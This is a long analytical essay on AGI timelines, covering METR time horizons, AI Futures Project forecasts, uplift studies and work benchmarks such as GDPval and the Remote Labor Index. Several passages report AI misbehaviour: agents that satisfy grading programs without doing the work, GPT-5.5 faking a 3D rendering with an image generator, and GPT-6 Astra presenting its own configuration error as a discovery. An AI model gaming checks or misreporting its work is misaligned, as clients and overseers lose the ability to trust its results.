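Suppose an agent completes 89% of 15-minute tasks, 67% of one-hour tasks, 33% of four-hour tasks and 11% of 16-hour tasks. Its odds of success are 8 to 1, 2 to 1, 1 to 2 and 1 to 8, so they halve each time the task length doubles. The curve with k = 1 and h = 2 hours fits these results exactly. The 50% horizon is therefore two hours, although the agent never attempted a two-hour task. The 80% horizon is 30 minutes, where the odds are 4 to 1. If success fell more steeply, with k = 2, an agent with the same 50% horizon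 would have an 80% horizon of one hour.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that a time horizon measures how hard a task is, and that agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. People often misread it as the time an agent can work unaided. The eight days that Claude Fable 5.2 spent directing other agents are a running time, so they don't give a horizon. A thousand one-hour mathematics problems don't make a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could split them up.

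A model's success rate can vary widely among tasks at its 50% horizon. GPT-5 had a horizon of about two hours and seventeen minutes on METR's first set of tasks. It always succeeded at about a third of the tasks of roughly that length, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

### From two seconds to a working week

The longest horizon of any model doubled about every seven months between 2019 and early 2025, rising from two seconds for GPT-2 to about 50 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

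METR enlarged its task suite from 170 to 228 tasks early in 2026 and re-estimated the time horizons of 14 of its 33 models. The doubling time over the whole period stayed at 196 days, but it fell from 165 days to 131 for the period since 2023, and from 109 days to 89 for the period since 2024. Some of this fall came from the new tasks. GPT-5's horizon rose by 55%, to 214 minutes, and one version of GPT-4's fell by 57%, though neither model had changed. METR thinks the added tasks probably differ slightly in difficulty from the old ones.

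Forecasts based on the older pace soon proved too low. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, who later joined METR, predicted that the best 50% horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year, with an 80% chance that it would be below about 40 hours. Within weeks METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at about 12 hours, and in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) called her forecast much too conservative. The blog post *METR Time Horizons* estimated growth at about tenfold a year and expected a slower pace to return in 2026 or 2027, once developers were spending a large share of their computing power on reinforcement learning.

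By then the test was running short of tasks long enough to measure the newest models. METR's estimate for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, added in May, was at least 16 hours, with a 95% interval from 8.5 to 55 hours. According to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, only five of the 228 tasks take people that long. METR now labels any figure above 16 hours unreliable.

On the example curve with k = 1, an agent that completes three of five 16-hour tasks has a horizon of 24 hours, and one that completes four has a horizon of 64 hours, so a single task changes the result by a factor of nearly three. The data on human times is also weak at this length, because METR had measured them for only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more and estimated the other 26.

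In June METR could not produce a robust figure for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, a problem that Metavert discusses under the heading of cheating. An agent that satisfies the grading program without doing the work gets credit for an ability it hasn't shown, so METR's staff have to check suspicious runs by hand.

METR released a harder suite of tasks on 20 November 2026, alongside *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The suite includes tasks that METR expects to take people far longer than the old ones, and some that are more open-ended. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing figures from The Information, reports that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of tasks models can finish is doubling about every 3.6 months. That is about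 tenfold growth a year, so the expected slowdown has not happened.

A working year is about fifty working weeks. Starting from Astra's release in September 2026, the horizon would reach a working year in about May 2028 if it doubled every 3.6 months, and in December 2029 if it doubled every seven months.

### How far to trust the trend

METR's estimate of how quickly time horizons double is more robust than its estimates of the horizons themselves. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reran METR's analysis while treating human times as uncertain, since METR ignores failed human attempts and some tasks have only a few successful ones. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. Counting failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%, and a systematic error as large as the usual difference between testers would shift them by a factor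 of 2.3 in either direction. At 3.6 months per doubling, a shift that large would change the date of reaching a given horizon by about four months. ErnestScribbler could not rule out that METR gave harder tasks to stronger people, which would also affect the doubling time.

Multiplying the time a task takes humans by the same factor may also not always make it harder for AI by the same amount. METR wrote in March, in *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), that letting a task's difficulty for AI differ from its human time was unlikely to move results outside the existing error bars. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, made that change for 26 models and found that difficulty barely rises between two-minute and thirty-minute tasks, but rises fairly steadily elsewhere. Going from three minutes to thirty was therefore much easier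 than going from thirty minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. Some of the apparent speed of earlier progress may come from models crossing the range where difficulty barely rises. This matters less for extrapolating from a week to a year, provided difficulty keeps rising steadily beyond the longest tasks tested.

A larger worry is that the tasks are better defined than most work. METR chooses tasks with clear instructions and an automatic check, and its testers start with no background knowledge of the project. A two-hour task is therefore one that a new employee or freelancer could do in two hours, and METR says an experienced team member would probably be quicker. It also found that agents did much worse when people judged the work as a whole than when a program marked it. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* complains that people nevertheless post the graph as evidence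 that AI will soon replace a large share of knowledge workers.

Internal company data supports the complaint. According to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), OpenAI reported in November that its agents finish 46% of delegated research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. A working week is more than ten times as long as those tasks. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) calculates that at 80% success, horizons extrapolated from METR's data are 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's.

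Part of that gap comes from Naam's extrapolation and part from how task length is measured, since a task that takes a newcomer a week may take the researcher who delegated it a day. A constant ratio of 33 would delay a forecast date by about five doublings, or a year and a half at the recent pace. But Naam finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations implied. If that continues, performance on real research work will fall further behind the trend, and a fixed delay won't correct the forecast.

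METR found the same weakness in its own new tasks. When it had models design evaluations for AI systems, its staff judged none of the evaluations useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Coding can stand in for other domains only if progress on tasks that a program can check carries over to tasks it can't.

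METR's follow-up work in other fields gives that idea some support. METR found similar exponential trends but very different horizons, and it expects horizons across all paid work to range over several orders of magnitude. If a field's horizon is a hundredth as long as coding's and also doubles every 3.6 months, that field is two years behind coding.

### The AI Futures Project's milestones

The most detailed forecast built on coding comes from the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group. Its members include Daniel Kokotajlo, who used to work at OpenAI, and Eli Lifland. In 2025 they published AI 2027, a scenario in which AI goes from automating all coding to superintelligence in the course of 2027. Their current forecasts use a mathematical model, the AI Futures Model, with four main milestones:

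| Milestone | Definition |
|---|---|
| Automated Coder | An AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software |
| Superhuman AI Researcher | An AI company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on a team of the best human researchers without AI |
| Top-Expert-Dominating AI | AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks |
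| Superintelligence | AI much better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks |

The first two definitions depend on what a company would choose, so they don't need a list of tasks. They also allow AI to be bad at part of the job if it makes up for this elsewhere. But Top-Expert-Dominating AI and superintelligence cover virtually all cognitive tasks, and Top-Expert-Dominating AI is close to the strict definitions of AGI that require a system to pass nearly everywhere.

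The model tracks one quantity, effective compute, which combines the computing power used to train an AI system with how efficiently the software uses it. More effective compute makes a system more capable, and every tenfold increase adds the same number of points to its score on the Epoch Capabilities Index. Human engineers and AI agents supply the coding labour. As AI does more of it, researchers get through experiments faster, software becomes more efficient, and effective compute grows faster.

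Once coding is automated, someone still has to decide which experiments are worth running. The group calls this research taste, and treats it as a second ability that improves with effective compute. When AI has better taste than the best human researchers and also does the coding, it can replace them. The model then continues the same process until AI matches top experts in everything else. In August 2026 the group slowed this last stage slightly, because it had been ignoring the time needed to train a new system before anyone could benefit from a better algorithm.

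The speed of the second half of the chain depends on two numbers. The first is the slope of research taste, meaning how quickly AI's taste rises as its general capability does. Kokotajlo sets this at 3 and Lifland at 2.3, up from his earlier 2.1. The second is the ratio of the value of a top researcher's taste to that of a median researcher's, which both set at about 4. They therefore disagree mainly about how fast AI improves at research judgement, and METR's November results are among the few pieces of evidence on that.

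### How the medians moved

In the first version of the model, described in AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), full automation of coding came three to five years later than in the group's work for AI 2027. The group had become less optimistic about how much AI would speed up research before it could do all the coding. At that point Kokotajlo's median forecast for the Automated Coder was late 2029 and Lifland's was early 2032.

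AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that by April 2026 the medians had moved to mid-2028 and mid-2030. Their medians for Top-Expert-Dominating AI also moved about a year and a half earlier. After METR revised its suite and several new models came out, both men shortened their assumed doubling time for the time horizon from 5.5 months, Kokotajlo to 4 months and Lifland to 4.5. Kokotajlo also lowered the 80% horizon he thinks an Automated Coder needs from three years to one, because a single model, Claude Opus 4.6, had impressed him. At a doubling every four months, that change alone accounts for about six months, or roughly a third of the shift in his median.

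The two-year difference between them in April had several causes. Lifland expected slower doubling, and he adds time for undiscovered mistakes in the model. He did the same with the group's earlier model, which gave December 2028 for a similar coding milestone when his own median was 2030, and he thinks the later date has held up better. He also thinks a shortage of training data could slow progress more than the model allows. If the Automated Coder arrives later, so does everything after it, and a lower slope for research taste then lengthens the remaining steps. The dates for automated coding and for later milestones don't always move together, though. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of the *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), whose dates were otherwise close to Lifland's, expected automated coding sooner and top-expert AI later.

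### Measured speed-ups and revenue

Both men's forecasts had a weak foundation because nobody knows what time horizon an Automated Coder needs. Perhaps no finite horizon is long enough, or the concept stops making sense first. People also fail more often at longer tasks. If the horizon were defined as the task length beyond which an AI is less reliable than a person, it would become infinite once the AI was more reliable at short tasks and its success rate fell no faster with length than a person's. *Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)* suggests that the second condition has more or less held since Claude 4.5.

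In August 2026 the group therefore added two other ways to date the Automated Coder. The one they trust most is coding uplift, which is how many times faster engineers work with AI than without it. An uplift of 1 means AI doesn't help at all, so they assume that uplift minus 1 grows exponentially. If it doubles every d months, the time left is:

months = d × log₂( (uplift needed − 1) / (uplift now − 1) )

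Kokotajlo's median estimates were a current uplift of 2, a doubling time of 5 months, and a required uplift of 20. These give a wait of 5 × log₂(19), or about 21 months, which ends in May 2028.

The result depends heavily on the present uplift, which is hard to measure. A METR study found an uplift between 1.04 and 1.2, though METR thought this was too low because developers who expected AI to help them were less willing to take part. Anthropic's staff reported a median uplift of 1.25 in September 2025 and an average of 4 the following April. Using 1.04 in the formula with Kokotajlo's other numbers gives spring 2030. Using Anthropic's 4 without adjustment, and the 3.5-month doubling time that the group derived from the surveys, gives January 2027. Kokotajlo's estimate of 2 is between 1.04 and 4, and was partly a judgement about how much people exaggerate.

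METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a newer experiment that doesn't rely on self-reports. In this pilot, people had eight hours to speed up a program that fine-tunes an AI model. METR randomly gave each person either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. The Fable 5 group needed about 4.4 hours to match what the Opus group achieved in eight, so the newer model made people about 1.8 times as fast. The pilot covered only one task, and it can't show how much faster either group was than people without AI.

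The other addition is revenue. The group observed that the leading AI company's annual revenue has risen tenfold for every 15-point gain on the Epoch Capabilities Index, and extrapolated this trend to estimate the revenue of a company that had just built an Automated Coder. Revenue is easy to measure, but it also depends on prices and on how much computing power a company sets aside for customers.

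All three methods gave similar dates for the Automated Coder. Kokotajlo was struck by this agreement and became somewhat more confident. It is weaker evidence than it looks, because the same people chose the inputs for all three methods and admit they may have subconsciously leaned towards their existing views. They tried not to look at the results while choosing, with one exception in Lifland's case.

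In a separate check, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) compared events with the AI 2027 scenario. In February, they found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the scenario's speed. They raised this to about 75% in July, which would put the Automated Coder in mid-2027.

### The November forecast

Three months later the group changed its mind much more sharply. METR had spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. It estimated that Anthropic's score on an internal capability index had been rising 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026). METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the extra speed by October 2026.

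Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) estimate in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI had sped up progress to about 1.7 times the rate it would otherwise have had. Even Kokotajlo's version of the model, the most aggressive, had given less than a 4% chance of this by November 2026. Assuming nobody deliberately slows AI development, all the authors now expect a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027, and they put the chance of Top-Expert-Dominating AI before 2028 at 35% to 65%. In August, Kokotajlo had given a Superhuman AI Researcher a 50% chance of arriving before 2029.

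They reached the 2027 date by several routes:

| Method | Superhuman AI Researcher |
|---|---|
| AI Futures Model, keeping only runs that match a 1.7-fold speed-up | February 2027 |
| Research taste, extended in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Gain in uplift per point on the capabilities index | July or December 2027 |
| Share of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation | Late 2027 |
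| Speed-ups that staff report, extended exponentially | Mid-2028 |

The earliest date deserves the most suspicion because it comes from keeping only the few runs of a model that agree with a new observation. When an event happens that had a probability under 4% in a model, either the observation or the model is probably wrong, but filtering the runs assumes that both are right. Lifland and colleagues look for faults in the model, but call that analysis highly preliminary.

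The observed speed-up is uncertain, ranging from 1.1 to 2.9 times when METR changed its assumptions about the difficulty of the tests. Keeping the 80% share, AI's contribution ranges from 1.1 to 2.5 times. Most of the tests behind the index have clear goals and checkable answers, which is where AI is strongest. METR concluded that faster growth in training compute couldn't explain the change, but the public version of the report omits the specific evidence for this.

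Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, at first largely endorsed METR's findings but later had doubts. He points to another likely cause of the extra speed, the computing power Anthropic uses for experiments, as distinct from training its main models. If AI accounted for 40% of the extra speed instead of 80%, it would have contributed a speedup of about 1.4 times, and METR would have been much less surprised by its own model.

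### From research to everything else

Suppose AI research is automated on the forecast dates. The argument that AI would then catch up in its weaker domains depends on its remaining weaknesses being unsolved research problems. Current systems learn slowly from a few examples, forget what they did in earlier sessions and misread pictures that a child can follow, but better methods may fix each of these. A company with a very large number of tireless AI researchers, each better than its best human researcher, should find those methods much sooner. It could also have them build training exercises for fields that developers have neglected. Nobody would then need to forecast each domain separately. This argument assumes what Epoch AI calls a deep world, in which one underlying ability governs performance everywhere. The AI Futures Model is built on the same assumption, because it places top-expert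 AI further along a single scale of ability.

Limited computing power for experiments is one reason to expect a smaller speedup. Researchers have to test ideas, and how long a test takes depends on the available chips. If waiting for experiments takes up 40% of the time in a research project, making everything else instantaneous would speed the project up by only 2.5 times. Researchers with better taste need fewer experiments, which is why the slope of research taste matters so much in the model. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the company has built an automated research intern, able to do well-defined work that takes a skilled researcher a few days, and is aiming for an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Although OpenAI has every reason to be optimistic, it expects bottlenecks too. It says that overall progress probably won't keep pace with its measures of coding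 and experiments, and that people still set priorities and judge which results to pursue.

Scarce data is a different obstacle, and better researchers may be less able to remove it. Tadepalli argues that people with long timelines mostly dispute the step from automated research to top-expert AI. They expect that step to depend on things outside the laboratory, such as collecting data in fields other than AI research. METR's report on Anthropic contains no evidence about the step, so it shouldn't change the minds of people who doubt it will happen soon.

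AI research is unusually well suited to AI because the product is software and a researcher can usually find out by the next day whether a change worked. A negotiator may wait years to find out whether a deal was good. A clever enough system might still learn an experienced negotiator's judgement from very little data, as people do.

The evidence on AI's judgement is mixed. In August, the AI Futures Project reported preliminary results from P-Zero Research in which Claude Opus 5 matched human experts in research taste, but the tasks had checkable answers. When METR's staff judged evaluations that models had designed, they found none of them useful. Both results could be right if AI's taste is good where it has had plenty of feedback and poor elsewhere, which would leave other domains behind coding.

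Physical work slows some steps more than others. The definition of top-expert AI covers only cognitive tasks, so a system can meet it without being able to do manual tasks. But progress may still require new chips, power stations and laboratory experiments, which AI can't speed up as easily as code. Lifland expects AI to help with chip design and production too, so he shortens his forecast for the period after the Automated Coder. His co-author Brendan Halstead sets limits on that period to account for the uncertainty. In some runs of the model he caps it at two, five or ten years, because he thinks hardware automation would rule out anything much longer. In a quarter of runs he sets a minimum of six months, in case research has delays that the model leaves out.

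Giving each step its own probability makes the disagreement easier to see. Suppose two forecasters both give a 70% chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher before 2028. One gives a 50% chance that top-expert AI would then follow before the year is out, for 35% overall, the low end of the range that Lifland and colleagues give. The other gives 10%, for 7% overall, because they think data and feedback from other fields will take years to gather. A longer time horizon or a faster laboratory could change the first probability without changing the second. Tests in fields with slow or ambiguous feedback would do more to settle the second, as would checking whether the weak domains improve faster as AI research speeds up.

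The date when AI research is automated matters even if other domains lag. Morris and colleagues argue that a system with strong enough abilities in some domains could change society well before its weakest abilities are good. AI research is a likely place for this to happen, since agents that still misjudge philosophical arguments could double a company's pace of discovery.

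## Counting the tasks and jobs AI can do

Programmers and AI researchers are a small part of the workforce, and a forecaster who doubts that progress will spread from coding to other fields can measure those fields directly. The best-known definition of AGI that takes its domains from the labour market is OpenAI's, which Todd quotes as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Wages can supply the weights, so forecasters don't have to decide for themselves how much each domain counts. But OpenAI's wording leaves open several details that they would have to settle before they could check whether a system meets the definition.

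### What "most economically valuable work" could mean

Suppose office tasks make up 60 of the 100 tasks on a list, 35% of the hours people work and 55% of the wages they earn, and physical tasks make up the rest. If "most" means more than half, a system that could do every office task and no physical one would do most of the work by number of tasks and by wages, but not by hours. If "most" means 90%, it falls short on all three measures. Todd reads the definition strictly, as requiring that employers prefer an AI to a person for almost any job.

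If the list leaves out physical work, the same system does everything on it. Most definitions of AGI cover only cognitive tasks, but OpenAI's wording does not exclude physical work. Todd avoids the problem by setting separate milestones for AI that does most economically important remote work and AI that does most economically important tasks of every kind, including those that need robots.

Todd's remote-work milestone also requires the AI to cost no more than a skilled person. If a person does a task for $20 and an AI does it perfectly for $60, the AI may outperform the person on quality, but employers would have little reason to use it. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) write in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* that the price of Claude Fable 5.2 is already too high for many tasks. If the definition of AGI includes cost, the date of AGI depends on the price of computing as well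 as on ability.

### Breaking jobs into tasks

Most attempts to count the tasks and jobs AI can do start from O*NET, a US Department of Labor database that describes occupations and lists the tasks in each. It also includes ratings of each task's relevance, importance and frequency. These ratings are a rough substitute for the hours workers spend on each task, since a daily task may take two minutes.

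Exposure studies label each task on such a list by whether AI could affect it. In an influential 2023 study, Tyna Eloundou and co-authors counted a task as exposed if a language model, alone or with software built around it, could at least halve the time a person needs to do it without lowering the quality. They estimated that about 80% of US workers had at least a tenth of their tasks exposed, and about 19% had at least half exposed.

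Exposure figures measure the share of work that AI can help with, though people often read them as the share it can take over. An occupation would be 100% exposed if AI halved the time needed for every task, even if it could finish none of them alone. Exposure is therefore weak evidence about when a "highly autonomous" system will arrive. The exposure labels also come from reading task descriptions, not from testing models on the tasks.

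### GDPval

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), an OpenAI test, gave models actual work to do. It covers 44 occupations, chosen as the mainly digital ones with the highest total wages in each of the nine sectors that contribute more than 5% of US GDP. GPT-4o labelled every O*NET task as digital or not, and an occupation counted as mainly digital if digital tasks made up at least 60% of its weighted total. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience then turned their own past work into 1,320 tasks. Each has a request, often with reference files, and a finished piece of work for comparison.

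Other experts from the same occupation grade the work. They see the request and rank two or more unlabelled pieces of work, which takes over an hour per comparison. Patwardhan and colleagues had 220 of the tasks graded this way, five per occupation, with three attempts by each model and three graders per attempt. The grading wasn't perfectly blind, because OpenAI's models overused em dashes and Grok occasionally mentioned its own name.

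The best model at launch, in the autumn of 2025, was Claude Opus 4.1. Graders rated 47.6% of its work as good as the expert's or better. OpenAI reported 70.9% for GPT-5.2 in December 2025, but this does not mean that AI had already outperformed people at most economically valuable work.

GDPval covers much less than that. Its 44 occupations earn about $3 trillion a year, under a third of all US wages. If only 60% of their work were digital, a perfect score would cover work that earns less than a fifth of wages. The tasks also leave out anything that depends on proprietary software, unwritten knowledge or talking to people.

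The requests also contain the full context. When Patwardhan and colleagues cut them to 42% of their original length, leaving out details such as where to find particular data, GPT-5 did worse, mainly because it struggled to work out what was missing. Other experts rated how bad GPT-5's losing work was, and most often called it acceptable but weaker than the human version. They rated about 29% of it "bad" or "catastrophic", including roughly 3% that was catastrophic, such as a wrong diagnosis or an insult to a customer.

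### The Remote Labor Index

Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025), in *Remote Labor Index*, tested AI on whole freelance projects instead. Researchers at the non-profit Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI bought finished work from freelancers on the platform Upwork and added some projects from elsewhere. Each of the 240 projects includes the client's brief, the input files and the professional's finished work. One project was to make a new 3D model of an engagement ring with a different stone, and another was to make a 60-second animated advertisement for a tree-care company. The researchers sorted the projects by Upwork's categories because they found O*NET less suited to freelance work.

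Three evaluators judge whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's work as at least as good as the professional's. The automation rate is the share of projects that pass. The best agent at launch, Manus, scored 2.5%, or six projects in 240. Some agents delivered an eight-second video when the client wanted eight minutes, or drew floor plans that didn't match the client's sketches.

Weighting projects by price also changes the results. Manus's successful projects were worth $1,720 out of a possible $143,991, or only 1.2%. Grok 4 completed 2.1% of projects and GPT-5 completed 1.7%, but GPT-5's were worth more in total, $1,180 compared with $858.

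By July 2026 the best score had risen about sixfold. Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* gives 15.8% for Claude Fable 5, 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 6.3% for GPT-5.5. Clark (2026), reporting the same results earlier in *Import AI 464*, gave 16.1% for Fable 5. Part of the rise came from a more generous setup. Agents now get up to 24 hours per project, more than 30 professional programs and a second agent that criticises drafts until they improve. The budget per project was $30 at launch, according to Scale AI's *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, and is now $50, or $150 for Fable 5. Half of the projects cost $200 or less when a person did them, so Fable 5 may not be cheaper than the freelancer on many of them.

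### Why the two tests disagree

GPT-5 took both tests in 2025 and got very different results:

| | GDPval | Remote Labor Index |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the work | Experts' past work in 44 occupations | Freelance projects in 23 categories |
| Median time for a person | 5 hours | 11.5 hours |
| Instructions | Full context in the request | The client's brief |
| Judges | Experts comparing unlabelled work | Evaluators who know which work is human |
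| Time per judgement | Over an hour | About 11 minutes |
| GPT-5's result | 39% | 1.7% |

Most of the gap probably comes from differences in the kind of work. The Remote Labor Index has a lot of 3D modelling, architecture, video and audio, where an agent has to operate graphical software and look critically at the result, while GDPval has more documents, spreadsheets and slides. Mazeika and colleagues describe GDPval's tasks as ones that many professions share, such as writing and web search, and think the results show how much AI can help people but not whether it can complete a project. Their selection of projects for the Remote Labor Index may also have lowered its scores. For example, they left out back-end programming, one of AI's strengths, because evaluators couldn't easily judge it on their web platform.

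A whole project also gives an agent more chances to fail. If it produces a good floor plan but a poor rendering of the bathroom, the client won't accept the job. Length alone doesn't seem to be the problem, though. Models won less often on longer tasks in GDPval, but on the Remote Labor Index, the Center for AI Safety found that the success rate was flat or rose slightly with the time a person needed, so it decided against calculating time horizons. Models still can't transcribe a piece of music, which a skilled person can do quickly, but they can make some digital art in minutes that would take a person hours.

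Windfall Trust's *Brief #1* attributes the gap to the instructions, because GDPval's requests are detailed and the briefs that freelancers receive are underspecified. GPT-5's trouble with shortened requests supports this explanation. But Mazeika and colleagues checked that each brief and its files held enough information to finish the project, so I don't think vagueness explains the whole gap.

The difference in grading standards doesn't explain the gap either. GDPval counted acceptable work as a loss if it was weaker than the expert's. On the Remote Labor Index, slightly weaker work could in principle pass if a reasonable client would accept it.

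Neither test samples the whole economy, and some researchers think a test shouldn't try to. Kan and colleagues, writing for the research firm SemiAnalysis, call it a mistake to choose domains by share of GDP or from O*NET. Their own test, GDPx, has 206 tasks in fields where they expect the best models to matter most, such as chip design, biology and law. It leaves out government and real estate. This is a sensible way to track the leading models, but GDPx can't show whether AI outperforms people at most economically valuable work, because it omits some of that work.

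### Epoch AI's attempt to automate its own work

Epoch AI ran a narrower and more realistic test by giving AI models the work its own staff do (Mantell and Stewart 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). Six models attempted 11 tasks in five areas: graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on data centres and the design of experiments. Each model got roughly the context of a new employee, with its own workspace and Google account, and had one attempt at each task without human help.

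Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra scored highest in October 2026, meeting 65% of the criteria Epoch AI would use to judge an employee's work. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) warn in *We tried to automate Epoch* that this doesn't mean the work is 65% of the way to automation, because the models may have met the easier criteria. Epoch AI would have rejected all of the work or sent it back for revision if a person had submitted it, so the models completed none of the tasks by that standard.

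Astra's worst mistake shows what the missing 35% can involve. In a pilot experiment on other AI models, Astra set their output limit too low, and 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then reported these failures as an important finding about the models' abilities. Fable 5.1 was given many examples of Epoch AI's house style but produced a cluttered chart, while a staff designer drew a simple one.

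Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra also fell short when Hong repeated the exercise in November. But the test makes AI look further from automating the work than it is, because it leaves out tasks that AI can already do. Hong and colleagues removed a basic charting task because Fable 5.1 usually gets it right on the first attempt, and Epoch AI now partly automates that step in its daily work. If researchers keep dropping such tasks, AI will keep falling short on the test even as it does more of the work. Measuring the share of Epoch AI's work that AI now does would require including the dropped tasks.

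### From tasks to jobs

Even a complete, well-weighted count of tasks wouldn't show how many jobs AI can do. An AI might be able to do 90 of the 100 tasks in ten jobs of ten tasks each. If all ten failures fall in one job, it can do the other nine jobs on its own, but if each job has one failure, it can do none. The dates when AI can do most tasks and most jobs could therefore be years apart, and the gap depends on whether AI's failures are concentrated in a few occupations or spread across all of them.

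Imperfect reliability widens the gap between the tasks and the jobs AI can do when one step depends on another. If a job needs 20 steps in a row and each independently succeeds 95% of the time, the whole job succeeds about 36% of the time (0.95^20).

Checking and retrying make the job much more likely to succeed. Suppose a checker catches 80% of the errors and the AI retries each of those steps once, with the same 95% chance of success. Each step then succeeds 98.8% of the time, and the whole job succeeds about 79% of the time. With a perfect checker and one retry per step, the job succeeds 95% of the time.

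This arithmetic assumes that a second attempt is as likely to succeed as the first, which is often false. GPT-5 always failed a third of the tasks near its time horizon, so more retries would not have helped with those. If half of the errors in the 20-step job can't be fixed by retrying, even a perfect checker and unlimited retries would raise the success rate to only about 60%.

AI checkers also tend to share the weaknesses of AI workers. The Center for AI Safety built an automated judge for its freelance projects and tuned it on older models. The judge approved 17.9% of GPT-5.5's work, while human evaluators accepted 6.3%, so at least 65% of the work the judge approved was unacceptable. In one project, GPT-5.5 had used an image generator to fake a rendering of a bathroom, and nobody could discover this without looking at the 3D model.

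A person can do the checking, at a price. Patwardhan and colleagues estimate the average time for a task when an expert tries the model once, reviews the result and does the work personally if it isn't good enough:

expected time = M + R + (1 − w) × H

Here M is the model's time, R is the review time, w is the share of the model's work that is good enough, and H is the time the expert would need alone. On average, H was 404 minutes and R was 109. For GPT-5, M was about 4.5 minutes and w was 39%, so the total is 4.5 + 109 + 0.61 × 404 ≈ 360 minutes, about 1.1 times as fast as the expert working alone. If the expert had used the model's work without reviewing or redoing any of it, the speed-up would have been about 90 times.

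With these numbers, a model has to succeed about 28% of the time to save any time. GPT-4o succeeded 12.5% of the time, so it made the expert slower. Even a model that always succeeded would make the expert only about 3.6 times as fast if the expert still reviewed everything. Patwardhan and colleagues think the formula understates the time saved, since people get quicker at reviewing and learn to write better requests. But it also leaves out the cost of catastrophic mistakes. If 2% of a model's results were catastrophic, each cost $20,000 and nobody caught them, the expected loss would be $400 per task, more than the $361 that an expert's work on the average task cost.

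In the 20-step job, AI would fail at one step on average. A person who reviewed every step in 27% of the time it takes to do it, and then did the failed one, would finish the job in about a third of the usual time. The employer would still need a person, but that person could do the work of three. AI would have done most of the tasks but not taken over the job, and it would not have met OpenAI's definition on Todd's reading.

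The list of jobs also changes as machines take over some of them. Mazeika and colleagues note that electronic calculators replaced the people whose job was to calculate, but those people could then do other work that calculators couldn't. They expect an AI able to do all current remote work to be general enough to learn new jobs as they appear. Until then, measuring AI against a fixed list of today's tasks can overstate how much it does, because clients reorganise work around the tasks left for people. OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a study of freelance work with Upwork, found clients already combining tasks in new ways.

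### Whether only the tooling is missing

In response to these results, some people who think AGI has already arrived say the models are intelligent enough and only need better scaffolding, the software that gives them tools, memory and instructions. If they are right, AI could pass the work tests soon, without a new scientific advance. Todd replied in April 2026 that some of the gaps look like gaps in raw skill, for example in knowing how confident to be in a statement or in running a vending machine while someone tries to scam it. He added that even if only scaffolding were missing, building it would be a big part of the challenge, and AGI would not exist until somebody had done so.

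One can test the claim by keeping the model fixed and improving everything around it. On the ARC-AGI-3 games, this raised GPT-6 Astra's score from 62.7% to 99.9%. The effect on professional work has been smaller. Patwardhan and colleagues told GPT-5 to convert its documents into images and inspect them before submitting. The share of agents that inspected their work rose from 15% to 97%, and black squares, which had appeared in over half of its PDFs, disappeared. But 64% of its slide decks still had serious formatting errors, down from 86%, and its win rate rose by only five percentage points.

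One can also keep the tools roughly fixed and change the model. Fable 5's automation rate on the freelance projects was almost twice that of Opus 4.8 in the same coding software, though Fable had three times the budget. Better access would not have prevented Astra from mistaking its own error for a discovery at Epoch AI, because the models there already had the files, accounts and context they needed.

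Skill and tooling are hard to separate. Agents working on the freelance projects tend to be too optimistic about their own results, which looks like a missing skill, but adding a critic agent partly made up for it. Skills also improve quickly, so a list of gaps goes out of date within months. Todd noted in April that the best models could not beat a Pokémon game made for children. By October, according to Mantell and Stewart, leading models were winning over 90% of runs of the strategy game *Slay the Spire* at its basic difficulty, although six months earlier they had struggled to beat it at all. At the hardest setting, the best model won 20% of runs, against an estimated 85% for top human players.

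### Clean tasks and messy ones

A more serious doubt is whether test results carry over to real work. In *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, a July episode of the 80,000 Hours podcast, Wiblin lists the gap between clean and messy work as one of the four biggest open questions in forecasting AGI. Tests favour the same checkable tasks that developers use for training, and the comparison with humans can also make AI look better than it is. Wiblin thinks an employee who knows the code well might finish some of METR's tasks in a tenth of the time METR's newly hired testers take.

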